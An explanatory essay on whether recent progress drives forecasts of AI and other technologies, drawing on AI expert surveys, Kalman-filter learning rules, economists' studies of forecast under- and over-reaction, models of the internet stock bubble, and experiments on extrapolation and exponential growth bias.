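# Whether recent performance shapes expert and public forecasts of technological progress

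## What it means for a forecast to follow recent performance

A technology forecast estimates when a technology will reach some ability, price or level of use, or how far it will have come by a given year. Forecasters usually know how the technology has performed recently. An engineer forecasting solar panel prices has seen last year's price, and an AI researcher has seen what the newest models can do. How strongly this knowledge affects their forecasts, and whether it affects them by the right amount, is a question for psychology and economics as much as for the study of AI.

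Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks published researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. The year by which they give this an even chance moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth, from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results. The researchers may have revised their views as they watched AI improve, or people may simply tend to put human-level AI a couple of decades away, whatever the evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) allow for both explanations in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND research organisation. They say repeated surveys capture how experts update on real events, such as the release of the language model GPT-3, but they also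 warn of a "moving horizon" bias, a tendency to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when someone asks.

The evidence for that bias is fairly thin, as the RAND team concedes. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts and non-experts both most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Such a collection can show that the answer is popular, but showing that forecasters ignored new evidence would require the same people's answers from before and after the evidence came in.

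### The events that people forecast

The phrase "human-level AI" covers several events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents set aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also judge feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive years before most employers used it.

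Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more than sixty years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, since occupations consist of tasks and one would expect the dates to be close. Anyone who compares an HLMI date from one year with an FAOL date from another would therefore mistake the gap between the two questions for a large change of opinion.

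Even the label HLMI is used inconsistently. An older definition, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, at one point apply this looser definition to figures that Grace and colleagues collected using the stricter one.

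### Extrapolation, over-reaction and under-reaction

Extrapolation means forecasting by projecting the recent past forward. If a system's test score rose by ten points in each of the last three years, the extrapolated score for two years from now is twenty points above today's. Where a trend persists, extrapolation may be the best possible forecast, so the term does not imply a mistake.

Grace and colleagues asked each researcher how much of the way to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. For example, an area that went a third of the way in ten years would have twenty years left. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years. The forecast when researchers were asked directly about HLMI was 24 years, which is close enough to suggest that they were extrapolating, though the projection concerned single research areas and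 HLMI concerns every task. The projection also assumed a steady pace. It would have been shorter if it had included acceleration, since 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there. But the forecast when researchers were asked directly about FAOL was 93 years. Judging by that forecast, the same researchers seem to pay hardly any attention to the pace they reported.

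Over-reaction means moving a forecast further than the new evidence warrants, and under-reaction means moving it less far. A researcher who brings a date forward by thirteen years may have done either, and the size of the revision alone is not enough to tell which. The terms also apply to bad news, so a forecaster who gives up on a technology after one disappointing year has over-reacted too. How far a forecast should move when progress speeds up depends on how the technology behaves, particularly whether its spurts tend to last.

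### Level, rate and returns

"Recent performance" can mean three things, and a forecaster may follow one of them while ignoring the others.

The simplest measure of recent performance is the level that the technology has reached, such as a price, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), or a time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The choice of success rate greatly affects the result. METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, as Sarma and colleagues note. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a lower baseline of 1.5 hours for April 2026 because it uses an 80% success rate, which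 models manage only on shorter tasks.

Most forecasts also depend on the rate of improvement, which is separate from the current level. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median member of the public said 3 hours, which is one doubling, or slightly more, in a little over eight months. Forecasters could not have derived those figures from the starting level of 1.5 hours alone. A surprising result can also change forecasters' view of the level without changing their view of the rate. If time horizons double every six months and a new model's time horizon is twice what the trend implied, forecasters would expect to reach every later threshold six months sooner. If they instead decide that time horizons are now doubling faster, they would bring forward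 their dates for distant thresholds by more than their dates for near ones.

Financial returns measure the technology less directly. Share prices already reflect investors' forecasts, so shares in AI firms can rise because people have become more optimistic, before any system has improved. They can also fall while the products get better, if competition reduces profits. When AI share prices and AI forecasts rise together, the returns may well be a result of the optimism. However, Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the informative inputs, because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong. They are warier of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because participants with a stake in AI companies may try to move prices to influence discussion of timelines.

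### Forecast date and forecast distance

The forecast date is the year in which someone expects an event, and the forecast distance is the number of years from the survey to that date. If a forecaster says 2060 in both 2016 and 2022, the date stays the same and the distance shrinks from 44 years to 38. If the distance had stayed at 44 years, the date would have moved to 2066.

Confusing a forecast's date with its distance from the present makes changes look larger than they are. Portfolio describes the movement in ESPAI as a fall in distance from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the first survey and the fourth, so the surveyed researchers moved the date itself 19 years earlier.

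This arithmetic partly answers the question about the moving horizon. If a group always answered "about twenty years", its predicted date would get later with each survey. The ESPAI date got earlier, so a fixed twenty-year answer cannot explain the series. However, 18 years is within the popular range of 15 to 25, so researchers may have shortened their forecasts until they reached that range and may now stay there. If so, the predicted date should get later by about a year for every year that passes over the next few surveys.

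Forecasts of human-level AI have moved later before. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, lists 19 surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, the earliest from 1972. Most of their aggregate estimates fell between 2035 and 2050, but estimates since 2016 were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070. These surveys asked different people, so the shift is weak evidence about any individual's forecasting habits.

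A forecast that always puts the goal the same number of years away is not necessarily mistaken, either. Someone might think that human-level AI depends on a breakthrough with a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it will have happened passes one half after about 34 years. If 2016 goes by without the breakthrough, and then 2017, the answer is still 34 years each time. The forecast date moves a year later every year, which is consistent with the forecaster's beliefs. Keeping the distance fixed would be odd if the forecaster also claimed that each year's progress brings the goal visibly nearer.

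### Who forecasts, and how surveys ask

AI researchers know the technology firsthand, though Grace and colleagues point out that their expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. Superforecasters are chosen for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and most are generalists with no special knowledge of AI. The public encounters the technology through products and the news. Investors put money behind their expectations, which are reflected in prices and in their survey answers about future returns.

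Experts, superforecasters and the public can look at the same record and disagree. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

Surveys track opinion over time in two ways. A repeated cross-section, such as ESPAI, puts the same questions to a new sample each time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that ESPAI's organisers contact researchers who have published at leading venues and keep almost all the questions identical, and that in 2023 they widened the pool from two venues to six. A panel puts the same questions to the same people more than once, as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is designed to do. Only a panel can show individuals changing their minds. In a repeated cross-section,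 the average may move because different people answered, which is called a composition effect.

The form of the question varies too. In the fixed-years framing, respondents say how likely an event is to happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they say how many years it will take for the event to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. Consistent respondents would express the same beliefs under either framing, and ESPAI gives each framing to half of its respondents to check whether they do.

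### What would count as evidence

A correlation between two series is poor evidence that one drives the other. Between 2016 and 2024, benchmark scores rose and forecast dates for HLMI moved earlier, but many other things also rose, and ESPAI provides only four readings to compare with them. Grace and colleagues ran their 2023 survey after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed public letters about AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation by governments around the world. Any of these could have led researchers to forecast earlier dates.

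Researchers' own sense of speed does little to explain their forecasts. The share who said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. It was highest in the survey with the latest HLMI date, the opposite of what one would expect if a sense of acceleration led researchers to forecast earlier dates. But the question compares two halves of a career, so it only roughly measures how they saw the last year or two.

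Comparing forecasts made shortly before and after a new result gives better evidence. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model. One question concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3 scored 24%, which exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered after it gave much higher forecasts. The question was the same and only weeks separated the answers, so the o3 result is the obvious explanation, unless the later respondents were more optimistic to begin with. Sarma and colleagues mention a similar pattern in prediction markets, which often shift quickly to earlier dates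 after a major model release. However, a higher one-year forecast for a single benchmark does not show that people changed their forecasts for HLMI.

Researchers can also ask forecasters to suppose that AI has performed well and see how their estimates change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, the study shows how forecasters think they would respond, which may differ from how they would respond to real results.

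A panel that was already running when a surprising result came out would be even more convincing, as would an experiment that showed the recent record to a random subset of forecasters and withheld it from the rest. Asking about unrelated technologies at the same time would also help. If a breakthrough in mathematics moves people's forecasts for mathematics but not for household robots, a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation. Unchanged forecasts are harder to interpret, because forecasters who expected rapid progress and then got it have no reason to change their predicted dates, however closely they were watching.

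## How far a forecast should move when progress speeds up

Suppose a technology improves twice as much in one year as forecasters expected. The extra progress may be luck, such as two unrelated breakthroughs happening in the same year. It may also mean that the underlying pace has risen and will stay higher. Forecasters should bring their dates forward a long way if the pace has risen, but only a little if the extra progress was luck. They rarely know which it was, so the right revision usually lies in between.

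### A rule for learning from each year

A simple learning rule gives the size of the revision:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observed rate − old estimate)

The forecaster is estimating the underlying rate of progress, for example in doublings per year. K, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the surprise that the forecaster accepts as real. If K is 0, the forecaster ignores the new year, and if K is 1, the latest year's rate becomes the new estimate. The rule is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity from rough measurements. *The Kalman Filter*, a section of an online textbook, writes the update in this form.

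The right K depends on noise, which is the part of a year's result that has no bearing on later years, and on drift, which is change in the underlying rate. According to *State Space Models, Kalman Filtering, and Regime Switching*, a statistics tutorial, K approaches 1 when the underlying rate is unpredictable and the measurements are accurate, and 0 when the rate is stable and the measurements are noisy. Sabatini (2026) explains in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* that if the rate never drifts, the best estimate is the plain average of every year so far. K is then one tenth in the tenth year and one hundredth in the hundredth, and it keeps shrinking.

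Statisticians call the simplest model with both noise and drift the local-level model. Each year the underlying rate takes a random step up or down from where it was, and the forecaster observes that rate plus noise. Let q be the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise. After enough years K settles at:

K = p/(1 + p), where p = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2

The quantity p is the forecaster's uncertainty about the underlying rate just before a new result comes in, as a multiple of the noise variance. Each result reduces that uncertainty, the next year's drift adds to it, and p is the level at which the two balance. If q is 0.1, then p is about 0.37 and K is about 0.27. A q of 0.1 means that if luck typically moves a year's result one doubling above or below the underlying rate, the rate itself typically shifts by about a third of a doubling a year. K is about 0.10 when q is 0.01 and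 about 0.62 when q is 1.

A forecaster who applies the rule every year is using a weighted average of the whole record. With K at 0.27, the latest year gets 27% of the weight, the year before it 20%, and the year before that 14%. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, lets the ratio of drift to noise change over time, so old data should lose weight faster in some periods than in others. This makes the benchmark harder to use. Forecasters may disagree about K because they disagree about whether their technology has entered an unstable period, and they will not be able to settle that from a short record. The history of solar and wind power offers some evidence of how noisy technology trends are in practice.

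### One fast year

If a technology must double its performance twenty more times to reach a goal, forecasters who expect two doublings a year will predict arrival in year 10. If the first year brings four doublings instead, sixteen remain.

A forecaster who keeps the rate at two doublings a year expects to wait eight more years, which moves the arrival from year 10 to year 9. One who sets K at 0.27 raises the rate to 2 + 0.27 × (4 − 2), or 2.54, and moves the arrival to about year 7.3. One who expects the past year's rate of four doublings to continue moves it to year 5.

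Two unexpected doublings save one year at the old pace, so the progress already made accounts for only one year of each revision. The revised rate accounts for the rest, which is 1.7 years for the forecaster with K at 0.27 and four years for the one who projects the last year's pace. Even someone who thinks the fast year was pure luck should therefore bring the date forward by a year. A forecaster who stays at year 10 has either missed the progress or expects future progress to be slower than the old pace.

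The revised rate matters more when the goal is further away. If the goal were a hundred doublings away and expected in year 50, the extra progress made in the same fast year would still bring arrival forward by one year. But revising the rate from 2 to 2.54 doublings a year would bring it forward by another ten.

A second year helps to show what goes wrong when K is too high or too low.

| Forecaster | Arrival after the fast year | If the next year brings two doublings | If the next year brings four again |
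|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old rate (K = 0) | Year 9 | Year 9 | Year 8 |
| Accepts part of the surprise (K = 0.27) | Year 7.3 | Year 7.8 | Year 6.1 |
| Projects the last year (K = 1) | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 5 |

A forecaster who assumes the fast year's pace will continue, and so brings the date forward by five years, has to take back four of them if that year was luck. If the pace has really doubled, a forecaster who keeps the old rate has to bring the date forward by another year each year.

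These figures hold only if a change in the underlying rate lasts. If spurts fade, forecasters should move distant dates less. For example, if the extra 0.54 doublings a year shrink by a fifth every year as progress returns to its old pace, the expected arrival is about year 8.1 instead of 7.3. The figures also come from dividing the remaining distance by a single best guess of the rate. A full forecast would include a range of rates, and the slow ones would push the average arrival somewhat later.

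### Whether revisions predict later errors

Nobody observes the true q of a technology, so nobody can look up the right K and compare it with what forecasters did. Economists look instead for patterns in the forecasts that a wrong K would produce. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, estimate this equation:

outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error

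The left side is the forecast error and the bracket on the right is the revision. If β is zero, forecasters moved by the right amount on average. If β is positive, outcomes tended to land beyond the new forecast in the direction of the revision, so forecasters had under-reacted. For example, if forecasters bring a date forward from 2060 to 2050 and the event happens in 2045, they moved ten years and should have moved fifteen. If β is negative, outcomes tended to land on the old forecast's side of the new one, so forecasters had over-reacted.

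Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a β of 1.23 (standard error 0.50) for the average inflation forecast of US professional forecasters from 1969 to 2010. When the average forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation tended to come in about 1.2 points above the new forecast. In their model β equals (1 − K)/K, where K is the weight forecasters give new information, so K was about 0.45. It would have been 1 if everyone could see the state of the economy clearly.

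An average forecast can move too little even if every forecaster makes the best use of what they know. Suppose each forecaster sees a slightly different and unreliable signal of where inflation is heading, and sensibly discounts it. When economists average the forecasts, the individual errors in the signals cancel out but the discounting remains, so the average responds too slowly. The median forecast in a survey of AI researchers, each of whom knows one part of the field well, could respond too slowly for the same reason.

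Reputation can produce the same result. A forecaster whose clients dislike revisions will adjust a forecast only partly, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this also gives a positive β. They doubt that reputation is the main cause, because they found similar results for academics, banks, other businesses and consumers, and consumers have no clients to please. They also found that forecasters adjusted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with little delay. Forecasters may respond faster to big, visible events than to gradual change. If that holds for AI too, their response to the launch of a famous product would be a poor guide to how they treat a steady rise in benchmark scores.

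Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, however. In *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, Fuhrer (2019) found that individuals anchored their forecasts inefficiently to their own earlier ones. This held in every survey he used and for every variable, including inflation, unemployment and interest rates. He concluded that explanations based on noisy or infrequent information fail for individual forecasts.

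Forecast errors that look predictable in hindsight may also not have been irrational. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post by researchers about their own working paper, reports that forecasters do not repeat the same systematic errors, and attributes this to unforeseeable changes in the economy. If so, a pattern that is clear in forty years of data may have been no use to forecasters at the time. The same caution seems to apply to AI, where the methods behind progress have changed within a few years.

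### Whether revisions predict later revisions

Researchers cannot yet run the regression of errors on revisions for the events that matter most in surveys of AI researchers, because calculating an error requires a known outcome. For example, nobody can yet say how wrong a forecast of HLMI for 2060 is. Researchers can score forecasts of benchmark scores and prices for a given year once that year arrives.

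Another test uses only the forecasts, so it works for events that have not happened yet. A forecaster who expects next year's forecast to be earlier than today's should move today's forecast earlier. Successive forecasts of one event should therefore form a martingale, a series whose expected next value is its present value. Forecasters are absorbing news too slowly if their revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and over-reacting if their revisions tend to reverse, as with the forecaster who moved from year 10 to year 5 and back to year 9.

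Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied this idea to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In fifty of his fifty-one tests, revisions were positively correlated with earlier revisions, which points to under-reaction. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, repeated the exercise with almost 190,000 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. When the average forecast for an advanced economy moved by one point over three months, a further revision of about 0.4 points in the same direction tended to follow, even late in the year being forecast. The pattern was weaker in individual forecasts, as one would expect if averaging causes part of it.

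Dovern and colleagues chose the test because it let them avoid deciding which version of the official growth figures to count as the outcome. This advantage is much greater for HLMI, but there are far fewer data. The test needs at least three forecasts of the same event to produce one pair of revisions. ESPAI's four surveys produce two pairs, and different people answered each survey.

The test also needs care when the event could have happened already. The forecaster in the earlier example, who gives a breakthrough a 2% chance every year, would in 2016 have put the chance of one by 2050 at about 50%. After ten years without a breakthrough, the figure would be 38%. Each uneventful year lowers it, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The martingale property holds across all possible futures, including those in which the breakthrough came early, but surveys about when it will happen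 continue only if it hasn't happened yet. This can explain a run of revisions to later dates, but not the run of revisions to earlier dates that ESPAI found.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that forecasters use the evidence well. Someone who names 2060 every year, whatever the evidence, would pass because they have no revisions to correlate.

### A boom that two theories explain

Economists get much more data from share prices, because investors revise them every trading day. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) shows that the price of a new technology's shares can soar and collapse even when investors are rational, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that they over-reacted to a few good years.

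In their model, a new technology raises or lowers productivity by an unknown amount. Investors watch a few small firms use it and update their estimate, much as in the learning rule, and the economy adopts the technology on a large scale only if the estimate gets high enough. Good results raise the profits investors expect, which pushes share prices up, but they also make large-scale adoption more likely, which makes the shares riskier to hold. While only a few small firms use the technology, its failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, everyone is exposed, and investors will hold the shares only at a lower price. The effect on profits is stronger early on and the effect of risk is stronger later, so prices rise and then fall even as results stay good.

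Investors in the model could not have predicted the fall in stock prices. Pastor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and the economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of them. Prices rise and then fall in the average across that 2%, but across all 50,000 histories, investors earned the returns they had expected. Historians see a bubble because they study the technologies that succeeded, which investors at the time thought were unlikely to succeed.

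Pastor and Veronesi compare the model with the internet boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. In a version of the model with fast adoption, prices rise fivefold and then halve, a smaller fall than the real one. The model also implies that technology shares should have moved more closely with the wider market as adoption approached. The Nasdaq's market beta, the usual measure of this, doubled between 1997 and 2002.

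Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2016), in *Extrapolation and Bubbles*, explain the same boom with investors who extrapolate. In their model, 70% of investors expect future price rises to match a weighted average of past ones, with more weight on recent ones. This has the same form as the learning rule. Barberis and colleagues base the weights on surveys of investors, and the latest year gets about a third of the total, close to the K of 0.27 in the worked example. These investors are wrong to apply the rule to this asset because news about its value in one quarter doesn't help predict the news in the next, so past rises are no reason to expect the value to keep rising.

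In one of their simulations, investors at first expect an asset to pay out 100 at the end of its life. Four quarters of good news add 18 to that expected payout, but the price rises by more than twice as much. The news raises the price, the rise attracts extrapolators, and their buying raises it further. Investors who care about the asset's value sell all their holdings, and because the model does not let them bet against the asset, they can do nothing more to hold the price down. Once the good news stops, the price rises more slowly, and as the big gains become less recent, the extrapolators become less eager to buy. The price then collapses without any bad news.

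Both models fit the Nasdaq's rise and fall, and each has other evidence to support it. Barberis and colleagues cite trading between 1998 and 2002, when people traded internet shares most heavily after the shares had done well over the previous year, with a correlation of 0.73. The relationship disappeared in the next two years. By December 1999, more than 40% of the mutual funds that owned a typical internet share had not held it a quarter earlier. Pastor and Veronesi's model cannot explain this trading because it has a single representative investor, who has nobody to trade with. But heavy trading does not prove that prices were too high, and Barberis and colleagues say their paper does not settle whether bubbles are irrational.

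Profits offer a more direct test of the rational account, in which prices fall while profits are still improving. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that the profitability of internet firms fell sharply along with their share prices. This drop in profitability would have lowered prices even without any change in risk.

Gutierrez and Ready also found a problem in the model itself. Its price bubble depends on the assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, and the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, good news brings adoption forward gradually, the risk builds slowly, and prices rise throughout. Pastor and Veronesi had reported that letting the economy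 choose when to adopt made little difference, but for that version they showed the ratio of share prices to the firms' book value. Gutierrez and Ready show that this ratio can fall while prices keep rising, because book value grows faster. They could still produce a bubble with extreme settings, which they consider implausible.

Gutierrez and Ready then followed the firms held by five AI-focused investment funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Share prices and profitability rose together, and faster than in the wider market. They cite a survey in which about 70% of firms were already bringing AI into their work, and argue that if Pastor and Veronesi were right, AI shares should by now be falling on good news. They made this comparison by eye, without a formal test, because nobody can measure how likely investors think economy-wide adoption is. But it weakens one rational explanation for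 a future crash in AI shares.

It is much weaker evidence about whether investors are over-reacting now. Prices and profits would rise together if investors were learning, correctly, that AI is more productive than they had thought, but also early in a bubble of the kind Barberis and colleagues describe, which starts with good news about real profits. To tell these apart during a boom, one would need to know what returns investors expect, and whether they expect more after prices have risen.

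## Experiments and investor surveys on extrapolation

Investors expect higher returns after prices have risen. In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six surveys of what people expected from the US stock market, with data from 1963 to 2011. The respondents were individual investors, consumers, chief financial officers of large companies and writers of investment newsletters. These groups differ a lot, but their optimism mostly rose and fell together. The financial officers' expectations, for example, had a correlation of 0.77 with those of investors polled by Gallup.

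Gallup asked investors how optimistic they were about the next twelve months, and for a few years it also asked what percentage return they expected. Greenwood and Shleifer used the answers from those years to convert the whole series into expected returns. The expected return peaked at 14.3% in January 2000, two months before the Nasdaq peaked, and reached its low of 3.9% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. When the market had risen by 20% over the past year, investors expected about 1.8 percentage points more over the next year.

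The past year's return accounts for 61% of the variation in Gallup's series, but only 13% among the financial officers. It accounts for almost none in a survey by the economist Robert Shiller. That may be because his measure was the share of people who expected the market to rise, which was usually around 80%.

Greenwood and Shleifer also estimated how far back investors look. In their formula, each quarter's return gets a fixed fraction, λ, of the weight of the next quarter's return. The average λ across the surveys was 0.56, so a return from four quarters earlier counted about 10% as much as the latest one. At that rate, the latest year gets roughly 90% of the total weight, compared with a third in Barberis and colleagues' model of bubbles. But estimates for single surveys ranged from 0.33 to 0.92, and at 0.92 the latest year gets slightly less than a third.

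These investors' expectations followed share prices more than how the companies were doing. Once Greenwood and Shleifer accounted for past returns and the level of prices, growth in company profits explained almost nothing more about those expectations. Someone who becomes optimistic about AI because AI shares have done well would be making the same kind of forecast, regardless of what AI systems can do.

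Some economists distrust these surveys because answers can depend on a question's wording and people may not mean what they say. But people seem to act on the beliefs they report, since more money flowed into share funds when Gallup's respondents were more optimistic (a correlation of 0.69).

Low returns tended to follow high expectations. For each extra percentage point of return that investors in the Gallup survey expected, the market's return above that of safe assets was about 7.5 points lower over the next three years. The one-year relationship was also negative but too weak to distinguish from chance, as was the three-year relationship in three of the five surveys with enough data to test it. The Gallup result covers only about twelve years of forecasts, or four non-overlapping three-year periods, and the data include two market crashes. Greenwood and Shleifer adjusted their statistics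 for overlapping periods, but that cannot make up for such a short history.

The evidence that investors were wrong is stronger than the evidence that one could profit by betting against them. If their expectations had been right on average, returns would have risen one for one with those expectations. Greenwood and Shleifer could reject this relationship for five of their seven measures of expectations, even over one year. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) draw a similar contrast between the surveys, in which investors expect higher returns in good times, and influential models of rational investors, in which they expect lower returns.

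### Rankings of individual stocks

The same pattern appears over much shorter periods. Da, Huang and Jin (2018), in *Extrapolative Beliefs in the Cross-Section*, studied Forcerank, a website where financial professionals and others ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do, usually over the coming week. Participants gave higher ranks to stocks that had recently done well, and a return from four weeks earlier counted about 9% as much as the latest week's. Losses affected the rankings more than gains did, and for longer.

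The drop to 9% over four weeks is almost the same as the drop to 10% over four quarters in the market surveys. Investors may therefore look back further when they forecast further ahead, such as a few weeks for a forecast of next week and a few quarters for a forecast of next year. The two studies involved different people and measured returns over different periods, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, a researcher might draw on a much longer part of AI's record to forecast HLMI than to forecast next year's benchmark scores.

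The stocks that participants ranked highly later did worse than the others. Buying the low-ranked stocks and selling the high-ranked ones would have earned 0.07% a day, or almost 18% a year, after adjusting for standard risk factors and the tendency of short-term price moves to reverse. Da and colleagues then used the participants' weights on past returns to predict how people would have ranked stocks that weren't on the site. The stocks with high predicted rankings also did worse. The part of the real rankings that past returns did not explain was also negatively related to later returns, so extrapolation was not the participants' only mistake.

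These forecasts are poor partly for a reason specific to markets, where extrapolators' own buying raises prices and so lowers their later returns. Greenwood and Shleifer note that surveys can help predict inflation and employment growth, and suggest that returns may be harder to predict because they depend on market prices, which adjust to investors' beliefs. Optimism about solar panels does not make next year's panels worse, and it may attract money that makes them better. Investors' poor record is therefore weak evidence that people who extrapolate a technology's progress will be disappointed.

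Forecasts of company profits avoid most of this problem. *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts* (Barmpoutis, 2014) compared financial analysts' long-term growth forecasts with companies' operating income four years later, using results up to 2011. The median forecast was 21% too high for growth firms, whose share prices are high relative to their book value, and about 1% too high for value firms, whose share prices are relatively low. The analysts had typically expected growth firms to grow by 20% a year, so an error of 21% after four years implies actual growth of about 14% a year.

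Analysts seem to have projected fast growth forward when it was about to fade. However, Barmpoutis sorted the firms by share price rather than past growth, and found that the forecasts hardly followed a firm's own recent returns or quarterly profits. An earlier study by Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis found larger errors for value firms than for growth firms in one-year forecasts, and Barmpoutis got the same result with newer data. Barmpoutis suggests that analysts tend to set short-term forecasts at a level companies can beat, which would make those forecasts a poor guide to what analysts expect.

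### A series with a known right answer

Market data cannot show what a perfect forecaster would have predicted, but an experiment can. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, asked more than 1,600 people to forecast numbers that a computer produced with a simple rule:

next value = μ + ρ × current value + noise

In the main version μ was zero, so the numbers varied around zero. ρ is the share of a high or low value that carries over to the next period. If ρ is 0, every number is pure noise and the best forecast is always zero. If ρ is 1, nothing fades and the best forecast is the latest value. Landier and colleagues varied ρ from 0 to 1 across participants.

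Each participant saw a graph of 40 past values. In each of 40 rounds, they predicted the next two values and then saw the first of them. More accurate forecasts earned more money. The noise was so large that a fully rational forecaster would expect to earn only about 2,800 of the 8,000 available points. About 90% of participants scored below a statistician who fits a straight-line relationship to all the data so far (a "rational learner"). Their scores were 26% lower on average, and they showed little sign of learning as the rounds went on.

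Participants systematically overestimated how much of the latest shock would last. They also stayed too close to their own earlier forecasts, which made the errors from extrapolation last longer. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 20, the right forecasts for the next two values are 12 and 7.2. A participant who acts as if ρ were 0.8 would forecast 16 and 12.8. If the next value is then 12, the right forecast for the one after it is still 7.2. The participant's rule now gives 9.6, but staying close to the earlier forecast of 12.8 raises the new forecast further, perhaps to 10.

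Landier and colleagues could separate these two errors because participants forecast the next two values in each round, so most values were forecast twice, in successive rounds. Extrapolation was the larger error. When the researchers changed how they reminded participants of their earlier forecasts, the tendency to stick to those forecasts changed somewhat, but the over-reaction to shocks stayed about the same. It also made no real difference whether participants thought they were forecasting a random process or something like GDP growth or house prices.

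Professional economists' average forecasts are sluggish, partly because each economist knows different things. In the experiment, every participant saw all the relevant data for the series they were forecasting, which may partly explain why the results seem to conflict.

### Steep and steady growth

In the experiment, high values tended to fall back. When a series instead grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each period, people make the opposite error and forecast values that are much too low. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria found it in 1975 in forecasts of pollution, whether people saw the figures in tables or graphs, according to *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's 2018 doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah.

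Meikle measured the size of the bias with 455 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They imagined putting $1 in a bank and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator or paper. Each person saw one growth rate and examples of the balance in the first few years. In the table, the error is the gap between a person's guess and the correct balance, as a percentage of the correct balance.

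| Yearly growth | Median error after 20 years | Median error after 40 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 73% | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | 76% | 99% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% | almost 100% | 92% | 95% |

Meikle reported the errors in dollars, which would grow with the correct answer even if people were always wrong by the same proportion. But the errors also grew as a percentage of the correct answer when growth was faster or the period longer. At 50% growth, $1 becomes $3,325 after 20 years, and the typical guess was around $40, about 1% of the correct answer.

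A guess of $40 implies growth of about 20% a year instead of 50%. At 20%, the balance would take about 44 years to reach $3,325, so the same misjudgment could make someone's forecast date 24 years too late. However, Meikle did not ask for dates, and people may reason differently when they do not have to guess a huge number.

The participants knew the growth rate and knew it would stay constant, so their mistake was in the arithmetic. In trend damping, by contrast, people forecast less growth than the trend shows even when the arithmetic is easy. For example, if a company's sales have risen by 10 units every year, someone might forecast a rise of only 7 next year. A calculator does not help, because the forecaster may doubt that the trend will last.

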